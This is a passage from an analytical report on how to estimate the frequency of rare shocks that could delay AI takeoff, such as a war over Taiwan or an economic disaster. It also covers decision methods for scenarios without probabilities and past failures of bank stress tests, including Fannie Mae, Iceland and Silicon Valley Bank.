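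Chen and colleagues then studied a disaster model like those of Rietz and Barro, using American data from 1929 to 2011. The consumption data alone gave a best estimate of 1.2% a year for the chance of a disaster, but were compatible with a wide range of values. The four versions below are all at the edge of the 95% confidence region, and all match the observed equity premium:

| Chance of disaster per year | Typical fall in consumption | Investors' risk aversion | Dark matter |
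|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96% | 25% | 3 | 74 |
| 1.81% | 7% | 24 | 1.5 |
| 0.31% | 32% | 3 | 17,800 |
| 0.07% | 10% | 24 | 560 |

The highest probability is more than fifty times the lowest, but each is consistent with the premium, so the premium can't show which is right. Estimating the third version's disaster parameters as precisely as the model appears to would take about 1.5 million years of consumption data. In simulations where the relation between risk and returns changed halfway through, this version predicted the second half better when Chen and colleagues estimated its disaster parameters without using prices.

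This is less of a problem for Barro's own rate, which came from counting disasters in many countries, but it is serious for anyone who wants to estimate a rate without counting. To infer the risk of war from TSMC's share price, for example, a forecaster would have to assume how much investors expect to lose in a war and how averse they are to such losses. Depending on those assumptions, very different rates of war could fit the same price.

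### What forecasters can add

As well as counts and prices, people can consider whether China has enough landing craft to invade Taiwan, or who is likely to win Taiwan's next election. Forecasting tournaments provide good evidence that some people do this well. The Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and its best forecasters beat the others year after year.

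AI systems can now forecast about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points.

Forecasters have estimated the chance that China will invade or blockade Taiwan, but small differences in wording matter. On Metaculus, hundreds of people have answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), where "by 2028" means before 1 January 2028. A separate question, "Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?", had only 90 forecasters in November 2025. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* is a prediction market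 that settles the same way as the Metaculus invasion question. *Taiwan*, a note the consultancy Continuum Economics wrote after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, combines an invasion with a full blockade.

The last column below converts each forecast to a constant yearly rate. The first row is the superforecasters' estimate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used:

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Rate per year |
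|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% | 3% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 20% | 9% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 11% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
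| Continuum Economics, 2026 | Invasion or full blockade in 2027 | 5–10% | 5–11% |

These rates span a much narrower range than the historical interval. All the recent ones are also above 4.8%, the highest rate that fits 77 years without an invasion. They can be consistent with that record because China's military is far stronger now than it was for most of that time. But the forecasts then rest mainly on judgements about the present, which change quickly. The Metaculus odds for 2028 halved in about four months. The markets also disagree with one another. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quoted Manifold odds of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027, though its author thought this a bit high and had bet on it.

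The most recent assessment does not include a probability. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (October 2026) reported that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. They thought that an anti-corruption campaign had delayed China's military preparations, and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election first. If the governing party wins again, the danger could rise in 2028 and beyond. A constant rate would therefore put too much of the risk in 2027 and too little in the years after the election.

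### Surveys that are hard to turn into odds

Expert surveys are less useful because most don't collect probabilities. In *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares 2025), about 620 American experts rated 30 possible conflicts in November 2025. They gave "a severe cross-strait crisis" involving the United States a moderate likelihood, which the survey defined as an even chance of happening in 2026. Taken literally, that is far higher than any of the market odds, although a crisis is a much broader event than an invasion. But the scale had only three levels, with nothing between "improbable" and "even chance", so an expert who thought the probability was 25% had no good answer. The experts rated 28 of the 30 conflicts moderate or high, which, taken literally, means they expected at least 14 of them to happen within a year.

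The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks experts whether they agree that China will try to retake Taiwan by force within ten years. In its *Welcome to 2033*, 70% agreed, but only 12% agreed strongly. *Welcome to 2035* reports that the share who agreed was 50% in the 2024 survey and 65% a year later. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that it then returned to 70%. The share who agree doesn't determine the average probability that the experts would give. If the 70% who agreed thought the chance of war was 55% and the rest thought it was 10%, the average would be about 42%. If they thought it was 90% and 40%, the average would be 75%.

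Other surveys measure only whether experts think a risk has risen or fallen. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) polled 79 specialists and former officials in December 2025. Of these, 41% thought the risk of a US-China war over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, and 24% thought it was lower. Only 13% thought that purges had damaged China's military enough to prevent it from using significant force within two years. Ten months later, the American officials gave those purges as a main reason to expect no invasion before 2028.

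The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects several bolder predictions by individual experts. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 and again in 2023 of an invasion within two years. Neither invasion happened. In 2022 Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American scholar, was certain that China would use force in some form by 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. A forecaster should probably give these warnings less weight than the markets, where people who are repeatedly wrong lose points or play money.

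### Does forecasting skill carry over to rare events?

Most questions in forecasting tournaments resolve within months, and forecasters learn from the results, but a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance per year may wait decades to learn anything. Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

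The usual scoring also gives forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. If an event's true probability is 1%, a forecast of 3% triples the expected delay from that event in a takeoff model but adds only $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ to the expected squared error. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 40% adds 0.04, a hundred times as much, although it is only 1.5 times the true probability. Forecasters could therefore rank at the top of a tournament even if they are poor at estimating rare events.

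Checking whether small probabilities are accurate also takes many questions. Forecasters would need about 230 independent questions for the results to favour a correct forecast of 3% over a mistaken one of 1% by a typical factor of 20. They would need 37 to tell 60% from 40% equally well. The superforecasters' five-year period for a conflict over Taiwan ended in July 2026 without one, but that outcome was likely whether the right probability was 1%, 14% or 30%.

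Some of the skill plausibly carries over to rare events, because good forecasters start from the frequency of similar events and adjust it as news arrives, and both habits should help there too. AI forecasters could also make testing easier, because they can answer hundreds of questions about unlikely events at little expense. Such a test would still need events that don't share a cause, since ten questions about different Taiwanese islands would be nearly the same question.

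Forecasters can also look at smaller events that might precede a large shock. In a later note, Continuum Economics raised the chance of a full quarantine of Taiwan's shipping in 2027–28 from 10–15% to 20% because of the recent actions of China's coastguard. In a quarantine, the coastguard would control shipping without a full military blockade. Smaller events like this are more common than invasions, so forecasts of them are easier to check. But forecasters would still have to guess how often a quarantine leads to war.

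### When AI changes the odds

Shock frequency is also harder to estimate during a takeoff because AI progress may itself change it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their odds of war for this reason. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a motive to attack before that happens. According to the essay on Taiwan war timelines, AI could also affect whether and when China invades, though China's leaders might be more reluctant to risk Taiwan's chip factories because China gets much of its own compute from them. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

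The direction is unclear for financial crises too. Rapid progress could produce the profits investors are hoping for and prevent a crash, or it could attract more borrowed money and make one worse. It probably makes regulation more likely, since frightening new capabilities are one of the main reasons to propose a pause.

A shorter wait leaves less time for something to go wrong, but that reliably lowers the risk only for shocks unrelated to AI. At a rate of 3% a year, the chance of a war is 14% over five years and 3% over one. If the rapid progress that cut the wait to one year also raised the rate to 15% a year, the chance would be 14% again.

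Historical data can't show how much a takeoff would change the rate of large shocks, because there has never been one. Even with a long record, changes in risk are harder to estimate than the average risk. In a model Chen and colleagues studied, where the chance of a disaster rises and falls over time, the dark matter measure was 1.5 for the average chance of disaster but 262 for how long a rise in that chance lasts.

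Current forecasts don't provide an estimate either. The American officials who said in October that they expected no invasion before 2028 gave reasons unrelated to AI. Metaculus could ask for two forecasts, one assuming a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and one assuming it doesn't. The difference would be a useful measure of how much forecasters think AI matters. But only one forecast could be scored, and nobody has a track record on questions like this.

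### Which shocks have a usable range

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the forecast's time horizon. Forecasts since 2021 put the rate of an invasion of Taiwan, or a comparable conflict, at about 3–11% a year. For a milestone one year away, a war is unlikely at either end of that range. Over ten years, the chance of war is 26% at the low end and 67% at the high end, so a forecaster could hardly say whether to expect one.

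| Shock | Basis for the estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| American recession of any size | 12 between 1948 and 2025 | 8–27% |
| Invasion of Taiwan, if AI doesn't change the odds | Forecasts since 2021 | 3–11% |
| Worldwide economic disaster | Three in the twentieth century | 0.6–9% |
| Long loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Invasion rate, times a 10–90% chance of lasting damage | 0.3–10% |
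| Collapse of AI investment | A few past booms | No usable range |
| Legal pause in AI development | No earlier cases | No usable range |

A simulation can reasonably use the ranges for recessions and an invasion of Taiwan in the next few years, though the invasion range reflects only how much forecasters disagree, and they could all be wrong together. The range for a worldwide economic disaster is wide enough that a forecaster should run the simulation at both ends. The chance of losing Taiwan's factories is uncertain mainly because nobody has seen a modern chip industry go through an invasion, and less because of the rate of war. That lack of precedent is why the range for the chance of lasting damage is 10–90%.

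The four earlier investment booms that the BIS compared with AI all ended in a fall in investment, but the BIS chose them as examples of booms that went wrong. Without a list of technologies that attracted heavy investment where investment didn't later crash, a forecaster can't work out how often booms end badly, let alone in which year. For a legal pause, forecasters can put odds on a particular bill passing by a particular date, and check them within months. They can't do the same for the laws that governments might pass once AI is doing most of the research.

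## Can a scenario without a probability guide a decision?

Forecasters have no usable rate for a collapse of AI investment or a legal pause, but they can estimate how long either would delay AI takeoff. It is less clear whether anyone can use that estimate to make a sensible decision.

A hypothetical institute plans to test the first Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) for dangerous behaviour. It will need many computers and would like to buy them at the last moment so that they are up to date. If Taiwan's chip factories stop working before then, the institute won't get its computers, and a testing programme worth $100 million to its funders will fail. It could prevent this by buying reserve machines now for $15 million. A stress test can estimate the $100 million loss, but critics of stress testing argue that the institute can't decide from that estimate alone whether to spend the $15 million.

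### The objection step by step

Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, gave an early and influential version of the objection while working at the Federal Reserve Board. With one later addition, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Preventing a loss costs something, and whether it is worth the cost depends on how likely the loss is.
2. A stress test estimates the size of a loss but not its likelihood.
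3. So the result can't justify paying for prevention, or refusing to.
4. People have to decide anyway, so they rely on a probability that they haven't stated and nobody can check.
5. They would do better to state it.

The claim about unstated probabilities goes beyond Berkowitz, who thought that managers might not have any probability in mind and mentioned anecdotal evidence that some firms ignored their stress tests. Either way, Berkowitz wrote, the tests were in a "statistical purgatory", where a bank has a loss figure but doesn't know whether to worry about it.

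Berkowitz proposes putting the scenario inside the bank's ordinary risk model. If the bank gives a crisis a 2% chance, 98% of its simulations draw from normal conditions and 2% draw from the crisis. This produces a single forecast of losses, which the bank can compare with its actual losses. But even after a few decades, the bank would have little evidence about whether 2% was right, though it might be able to tell if the number was far off.

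Riccardo Rebonato, a former head of risk management who wrote *Coherent Stress Testing*, asks only for a probability of roughly the right order of magnitude. A useful stress test needs one to pass the "Should we worry?" test, according to *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* (Rebonato, 2015). Rebonato gets this probability from a Bayesian net, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. People find these conditional probabilities easier to judge. Hardly anyone can say how likely they are to end up in hospital tomorrow, but most people could guess that the chance is 40–60% if a car hits them.

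For the institute, the chain might be that a war breaks out, the factories stop, and the institute can't buy computers. If war has a 5% chance, the factories stop in half of all wars, and the institute then fails to find computers 80% of the time, the chance of all three happening is 5% × 50% × 80% = 2%. Rebonato recommends varying the inputs to see which ones matter, and finds that usually only a handful do.

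The difficulty is estimating the probability of the first event in the chain. Knowing what happens after a car accident doesn't help much if nobody knows how often cars hit people. For a war over Taiwan, the forecasts of 3–11% a year would give the institute an answer of about 1–4% a year, which is probably good enough for Rebonato's purpose. Forecasters lack that first probability for a collapse of AI investment.

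### The same dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued publicly about whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 but declined to say how likely any of them was. Critics wanted to know, for example, how likely emissions in 2100 were to exceed the 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one prominent scenario, or to fall below the 5.2 billion in another.

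The climate scientist Stephen Schneider was the leading critic. According to the summary in IPCC (2007), Schneider and others argued that if experts didn't assign probabilities, decision-makers would inevitably do it themselves, without the techniques experts use to control their biases. Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, replied with Grubler in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

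Schneider was right about what users would do. In July 2001, the month of that reply, two climate scientists who needed a probability range for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. The US Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that people given a high, a middle and a low scenario tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, so some developers always provide an even number. People may also think a scenario is likely because it is vivid or because experts included it.

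But this doesn't show that the experts' own numbers would have been much better. Emissions depend on what governments do, and governments react to forecasts of emissions. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this kind of reaction largely intractable in climate prediction. A takeoff forecast has the same problem if it frightens governments into pausing AI development.

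*How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) estimates the missing probabilities with two methods. One starts from economists' views on how fast the world should cut emissions and corrects for governments' tendency to ignore those views. The other assumes as little as possible beyond limits on spending and today's carbon price. They gave similar results, with median warming of about 2.75°C by 2100 and a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because both use the same spending limits and the same model of the climate and economy.

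Rebonato and colleagues also concede that users need probabilities less for ordinary financial scenarios, because they can compare those scenarios with decades or even centuries of financial data. AI forecasters have no such record for an industry like today's, so their position is closer to that of climate scientists than to that of bankers.

Knowing that one scenario is unlikely can help a planner, even without probabilities for the others. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* found that the highest-emission scenario in common use is unlikely in the second half of this century. A planner could therefore stop treating it as the default.

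### Minimum standards and minimax regret

A scenario without a probability can serve as a minimum standard. The institute's funders could require its plan to survive 18 months without new chips. The institute would then look for the cheapest plan that passes, much as an American bank works out how much capital it needs to get through the hypothetical recession in the Federal Reserve's stress test.

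The funders still had to decide that 18 months was worth paying for but five years was not. Berkowitz similarly argued that regulators can easily reject a stress test that is too mild but can't certify one as adequate without some agreement on how likely unusual events are. The standard therefore moves the judgement about likelihood from the institute to its funders. This can be an improvement, since the funders make the judgement once, in the open, and apply it to everybody.

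A second approach, minimax regret, tries to avoid the judgement altogether. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. The regret of an option in a given future is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that future, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. For the institute, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Cost if the factories keep running | Cost if they stop | Largest regret |
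|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the reserve | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 100 | 85 |

The rule favours buying. But it would also favour buying at $40 million, because the largest regret would then be $40 million from buying and $60 million from not buying. With two options like these, the rule always favours prevention that costs less than half the loss. An institute would make the same choice if it thought the factories had a 50% chance of stopping. So minimax regret contains an unstated probability here, and hardly anybody thinks the chance is that high.

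Adding an option can also reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose the institute could instead sign a free agreement to share a university's computers, which would limit its loss to $35 million if the factories stopped. The agreement's largest regret is 20, so the reserve still wins with 15. Now suppose the institute could also rent out its present computers, which would earn $10 million if the factories kept running and lose $100 million if they stopped. This plan is far too risky to win under the rule, but it raises the reserve's largest regret to 25 and leaves the agreement's at 20. The agreement therefore wins, though it is hard to see why a plan nobody would choose should decide between the other two.

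### Robust decision making

Minimax regret looks only at the worst case. Robust decision making uses many more futures and leaves the final choice to people. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, the RAND researchers who defined deep uncertainty, developed it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The steps are roughly these:

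1. Write down the goals, the possible plans, the uncertain inputs, and a model that connects them.
2. Run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures with different combinations of inputs.
3. Find the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. Look for changes that would prevent the failures cheaply, and test the changed plan in the same way.
5. Ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to justify choosing a different plan.

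A probabilistic forecaster might start with the same simulations as someone using robust decision making. The forecaster would weight the runs and report a distribution of outcomes, as Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). Someone using robust decision making sorts the runs by whether the plan worked, then looks for what the failures have in common.

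A common tool for this is the patient rule induction method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box around all the runs. It then cuts a thin slice, often 5% of the runs, off one side of the box, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this until the box is very small. The analyst then picks one of the boxes produced along the way, based on its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and its density, which is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.

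Suppose a plan fails if a milestone five years away slips by two years or more. A hand-picked grid of 100 shocks combines ten cuts in new chips, from 10% to 100%, with ten durations, from six months to five years. Under the earlier delay formula, with compute normally tripling every year, the plan fails in 24 of the 100 cases.

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
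| Cut of at least 60% for at least two years | 35 | 24 | 100% | 69% |
| Cut of at least 70% for at least three years | 20 | 19 | 79% | 95% |
| Cut of at least 80% for at least three years | 15 | 15 | 63% | 100% |

The middle box is probably the most useful. It misses a few failures, such as a complete halt lasting two years, but it gives the planner a short description of what to worry about.

The share of runs that fail depends on the range of durations tested, so 24 failures in 100 runs does not mean a 24% chance of failure. If the durations had stopped at three years, the plan would have failed in only 6 of 60 runs. Coverage and density also depend on the ranges, so the analyst's views about which futures deserve attention affect the results before the analysis formally considers likelihood. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is in many respects more subjective than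 ordinary forecasting, because people must decide which futures they are willing to remain vulnerable to. They also recommend ordinary probabilities where science can define the problem well, or where there is little opportunity to hedge.

In a 2010 paper, Lempert and David Groves applied this method to a Southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan became very expensive when rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Letting the agency adapt the plan as conditions changed eliminated many of the high-cost outcomes. Starting some groundwater and recycling projects earlier, and adding other measures if shortages looked likely, eliminated more. The agency could learn this without agreeing on a probability for a drier climate.

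Lempert and colleagues describe another case, in which the analysts considered likelihood last. Lempert and Michael Schlesinger compared strategies for cutting emissions and found that the best near-term choice depended mainly on the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. They plotted how high those chances would have to be before a government should abandon the robust strategy, so that a government using the plot would need to debate only two probabilities instead of dozens.

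AI policy has proposals of this kind but apparently no finished application. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, an online proposal from 2026, suggests that think tanks test their policies in tens of thousands of futures, and its author was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance. In one example, China blockades Taiwan, and the futures differ in whether the chip factories survive and whether the United States has stockpiled chips. The proposal acknowledges that governments may keep the warning signs secret until it is too late to adapt, and that think tanks using the same model may all miss the same danger.

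### Break-even probabilities

The last step of robust decision making has a simple version that needs no simulation. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would avert a loss $L$ if a shock with probability $p$ happened. Paying for it costs $C$ for certain, while doing without it costs $pL$ on average. The measure therefore pays if

$p > \dfrac{C}{L}$

The ratio $C/L$ is the break-even probability. If the measure would avert only part of the loss, $L$ is that part. If the measure has some value even without the shock, that value is subtracted from $C$. For example, if the institute could resell its reserve machines for $5 million, the break-even probability would drop from 15% to 10%. An institute that especially fears large losses should act at a somewhat lower probability than $C/L$.

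The decision now depends only on whether the chance of the event is higher than the measure's ratio, so it doesn't always need a precise probability. A record of one event in 75 years gave a five-year chance of anything from 0.2% to 31%. A measure with a ratio of 0.1% is worthwhile even at the bottom of this range, and a measure with a ratio of 40% isn't worthwhile even at the top. The location of the true chance within the range matters only for ratios in between, such as 5%.

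For the institute, the answer also depends on when takeoff begins. The range for a long loss of Taiwan's factories was 0.3–10% a year. That is a chance of 0.3–9.5% if a SAR is one year away, and 1.5–39% if it is five years away:

| Price of the reserve | Break-even probability | SAR in one year | SAR in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | Unclear | Buy |
| $15 million | 15% | Don't buy | Unclear |
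| $45 million | 45% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

An institute that accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast expects a SAR within about a year, so it can turn down the $15 million reserve without learning more about Taiwan. An institute that expects to wait five years would need to learn more about Taiwan before turning it down. For this decision, at this price, better evidence about AI progress may be more useful than better evidence about China.

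The institute may be unsure about the timing. Suppose it thinks a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving within a year. It could wait a year and buy the reserve only if the SAR hasn't arrived, but it would be unprotected in the meantime. If the price stays at $15 million, waiting is cheaper on average unless the chance of losing the factories in that year is above about 9.6%. That threshold is just above the range, so waiting looks better, though only slightly if the true chance is near the top of the range.

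### How much of the objection survives

The value of prevention still depends on how likely the scenario is. Minimum standards leave the judgement of likelihood to someone else, and minimax regret replaces it with an arbitrary one. A stress test doesn't measure likelihood either, beyond the rough judgement that its scenario is "plausible".

A loss figure can justify a decision when even a very wide range of probabilities falls entirely on one side of the break-even point. Berkowitz is right that the loss figure isn't enough by itself, since the range is still information about probability. But the range is much weaker information than the single number Berkowitz asked for.

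This even helps with shocks that have no usable probability range, provided that one measure protects against several shocks. Suppose a cash reserve costs 10% of the loss it would avert, and that either a war over Taiwan or a collapse of AI investment within five years would cause that loss. At 3% a year, the bottom of the forecasters' range, war alone has a 14% chance over the five years, so the reserve is worth its cost whatever the chance of a collapse. This reasoning could not justify a measure that helped only in a collapse.

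The claim about unstated probabilities is only partly right, because many people do supply a probability, as the climate scientists did with their 35 scenarios, but they don't have to. *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) gives the example of someone who buys a ticket for €30 that could win €100, and later sells it for €50. If this person is rational, we learn only that they put the chance of winning between 30% and 50%. Similarly, if an institute cares only about the average cost, its refusal to pay $15 million to avert a $100 million loss implies only that it puts the chance of that loss below 15%.

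The advice to state a probability is strongest when the break-even point falls inside the range, because the institute must then judge whether the probability is above or below that point. People can still disagree about how to turn a range into a number. If every chance between 0.2% and 31% seems equally plausible, the average is about 16%. If every doubling of the chance seems equally plausible, so that 1–2% deserves as much weight as 10–20%, the average is about 6%. Both averages favour a measure with a ratio of 5%, but only the higher one favours a measure with a ratio of 10%. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* suggests working with probabilities of different quality without merging them into one summary. The institute would then give its funders both averages and explain which one it used, so they can see how much of the decision was a guess.

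## How stress tests and probability models have fared in real crises

A loss figure is useful for a decision only if it is roughly right, and stress tests have sometimes been badly wrong. Supervisors have declared banks sound a few months before those banks needed rescue, and probability models did no better in 2007 and 2008. To learn from these cases, it helps to know whether the scenario was too mild, the model produced the wrong losses, or people ignored a correct result.

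### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies met the standard in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. In September the government took them over, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

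Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They gave OFHEO's model the actual house prices and interest rates, but it still predicted two-year default rates of around 0.5% in 2007 and 2008, when the true rates were about 2% and 2.5%. Since the scenario was correct, the error had to be in the model. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the old data, borrowers with down payments under 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down at least 40%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

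The scenario was too mild as well. House prices fell by 11% in it, against almost 18% in reality. They also rose by 2% over the first two and a half years, when new loans are at growing risk of default. Frame and colleagues calculated when each combination of model and scenario would first have shown that the legal minimum capital was too low:

| Model | OFHEO's scenario | Actual path of house prices |
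|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around early 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with credit scores, local unemployment and other variables | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

Either re-estimating the model or using the harsher scenario would have produced a warning three quarters earlier. Making both changes and adding the extra variables would have produced one two years earlier. But the right-hand column relies on hindsight, because national house prices had never fallen so far since records began. Frame and colleagues don't think a scenario that turns out too mild is enough to condemn a test, since preparing for every possible crash would cost too much. Leaving the model unchanged for six years is harder to excuse.

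The test also covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 would have missed them however good its model was. Government auditors had advised OFHEO against including future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative.

### Iceland in 2008

In the summer of 2008, Iceland's financial supervisor, the FME, announced that the country's four largest banks had passed its regular stress test. The scenario combined losses on shares, bonds and bad loans with a change in the value of the króna, and each bank had to keep a capital ratio of at least 8%. According to the pensions magazine IPE, the ratio fell under the scenario from 11.2% to 10.6% at Kaupthing, from 10.3% to 9.4% at Landsbanki, and from 11.2% to 10.8% at Glitnir. The government took over all three in early October.

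A scenario that costs a bank less than one point of capital is mild, but a harsher one might also have missed the danger, because the test measured capital and the banks were running out of foreign money. The Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010) reports that the three banks' assets had grown to nine times Iceland's GDP. By the end of 2007, the country's short-term debts were fifteen times the central bank's foreign reserves, so the central bank could not replace the foreign lenders if they stopped lending.

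The capital figures were doubtful too. In *Iceland's Failed Banks*, Flannery (2009) thinks it quite possible that bad loans had already made the banks insolvent by the time the government seized them. Shares were the main security for 14% of the loans at Glitnir's and Landsbanki's parent companies and 23% at Kaupthing's, and Icelandic share prices fell by 55% in the year after their peak in July 2007. Yet the banks had set aside less than 1% of their lending to cover losses. Other observers maintained that the banks were solvent until the end, in which case the test started from real capital but tested for the wrong danger, whereas if Flannery is right, that capital didn't exist.

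The banks had also found that they could keep passing the stress tests by holding more foreign assets than foreign debts. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and assets of 100, half of them in foreign currency. If foreign currencies rise by 25% against the króna, its assets grow to 112.5 and its capital ratio falls from 10% to 8.9%. But if its foreign assets exceed its foreign debts by 5, it gains 1.25 of capital and the ratio stays at 10%. Iceland's central bank let the banks hold extra foreign assets for this purpose. The commission thinks the central bank should have refused, because the banks would then have needed more capital and could not have lent so much.

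### Europe in 2010 and 2011

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010, and seven failed, according to Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*. Allied Irish Banks passed with a capital ratio of 6.3%, just above the 6% pass mark. Within months, Ireland had to put much of its EU bailout money into Allied Irish and Bank of Ireland to prevent their collapse, as Prosser notes in *The stress tests that meant nothing*. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran its own test, with an outside firm estimating the loan losses, and told four banks to raise €24 billion. Its target was higher than the European test's, but a shortfall that large suggests that the 2010 loss estimates were also far too optimistic.

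The next European test, in 2011, was supposed to be more credible, but City AM's *EU stress tests easier than 2010* reported that its scenario was milder in some ways, with share prices falling by 15% instead of 20%. Eight banks failed, in Spain, Greece and Austria, and the Irish news site The Journal noted that the European Banking Authority could not force any of them to raise capital. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably in July and needed a rescue in October. Neither year's scenario included a default by a euro-area government, though investors were already worried about one. In March 2012, Greece's private creditors lost more than half the face value of their bonds.

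Acharya, Engle and Pierret, in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, found that the losses projected in American and European tests compared well with estimates from market data. They blame the tests' shortcomings on the risk weights used to turn losses into required capital. The invented bank from earlier in the report held $40 billion of government bonds at a risk weight of zero, so it needed no capital against them. If those bonds lost a fifth of their value, its CET1 ratio would fall from 12% to 4%.

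The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test excluded some risky banks and did not ensure a minimum severity for every country.

### Poor warnings, better crisis tools

*Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) reports that few if any stress tests of whole banking systems uncovered serious weaknesses before the global financial crisis. Alfaro and Drehmann applied simple stress tests to a large sample of past banking crises. The vast majority of scenarios based on historical data were not severe enough, unless the economy was already weak. The models also failed, because statistical relationships tended to break down during a crisis.

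Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, conclude that macro stress tests are "ill-suited as early warning devices", partly because a financial system looks strongest when it is most fragile. In a boom, few borrowers default and rising prices make their collateral look ample, so a model estimated from recent data predicts small losses even as debt grows. An ordinary shock can then cause a crisis, because indebted borrowers and banks sell assets at the same time, which pushes prices down further. Models usually leave out much of this feedback, so using a harsher scenario only partly fixes the problem.

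Borio and colleagues think well-designed stress tests can be quite effective once a crisis has begun. By then, supervisors no longer have to guess which danger will arise or persuade bankers that it is real. They mainly need to find out how much capital each bank lacks and make sure the bank gets it. The American test of 2009, the usual example of success, did this with the Treasury as a backstop.

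### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had never taken the Federal Reserve's supervisory stress test. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure sets out which tests applied:

| Test | When it applied to SVB |
|---|---|
| Annual capital test run by the bank itself | 2014 to 2018 |
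| Supervisory test run by the Federal Reserve | First one due in 2024 |
| Internal liquidity test required by federal rules | From July 2022 |

A 2018 law and the rules that followed it ended the first of these and delayed the second. Under the old rules, SVB would have taken a supervisory test every year from 2020.

Taking the Fed's stress test earlier might not have helped Silicon Valley Bank. CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) reports that, except in 2013 and 2015, short-term rates plunged in a recession in almost all the scenarios. In the Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023), three-month rates fell to near zero and the ten-year yield fell by nearly 3.25 points, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The Fed added a separate market shock with higher inflation that year, but only for the largest American banks,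 and the results did not affect their capital requirements.

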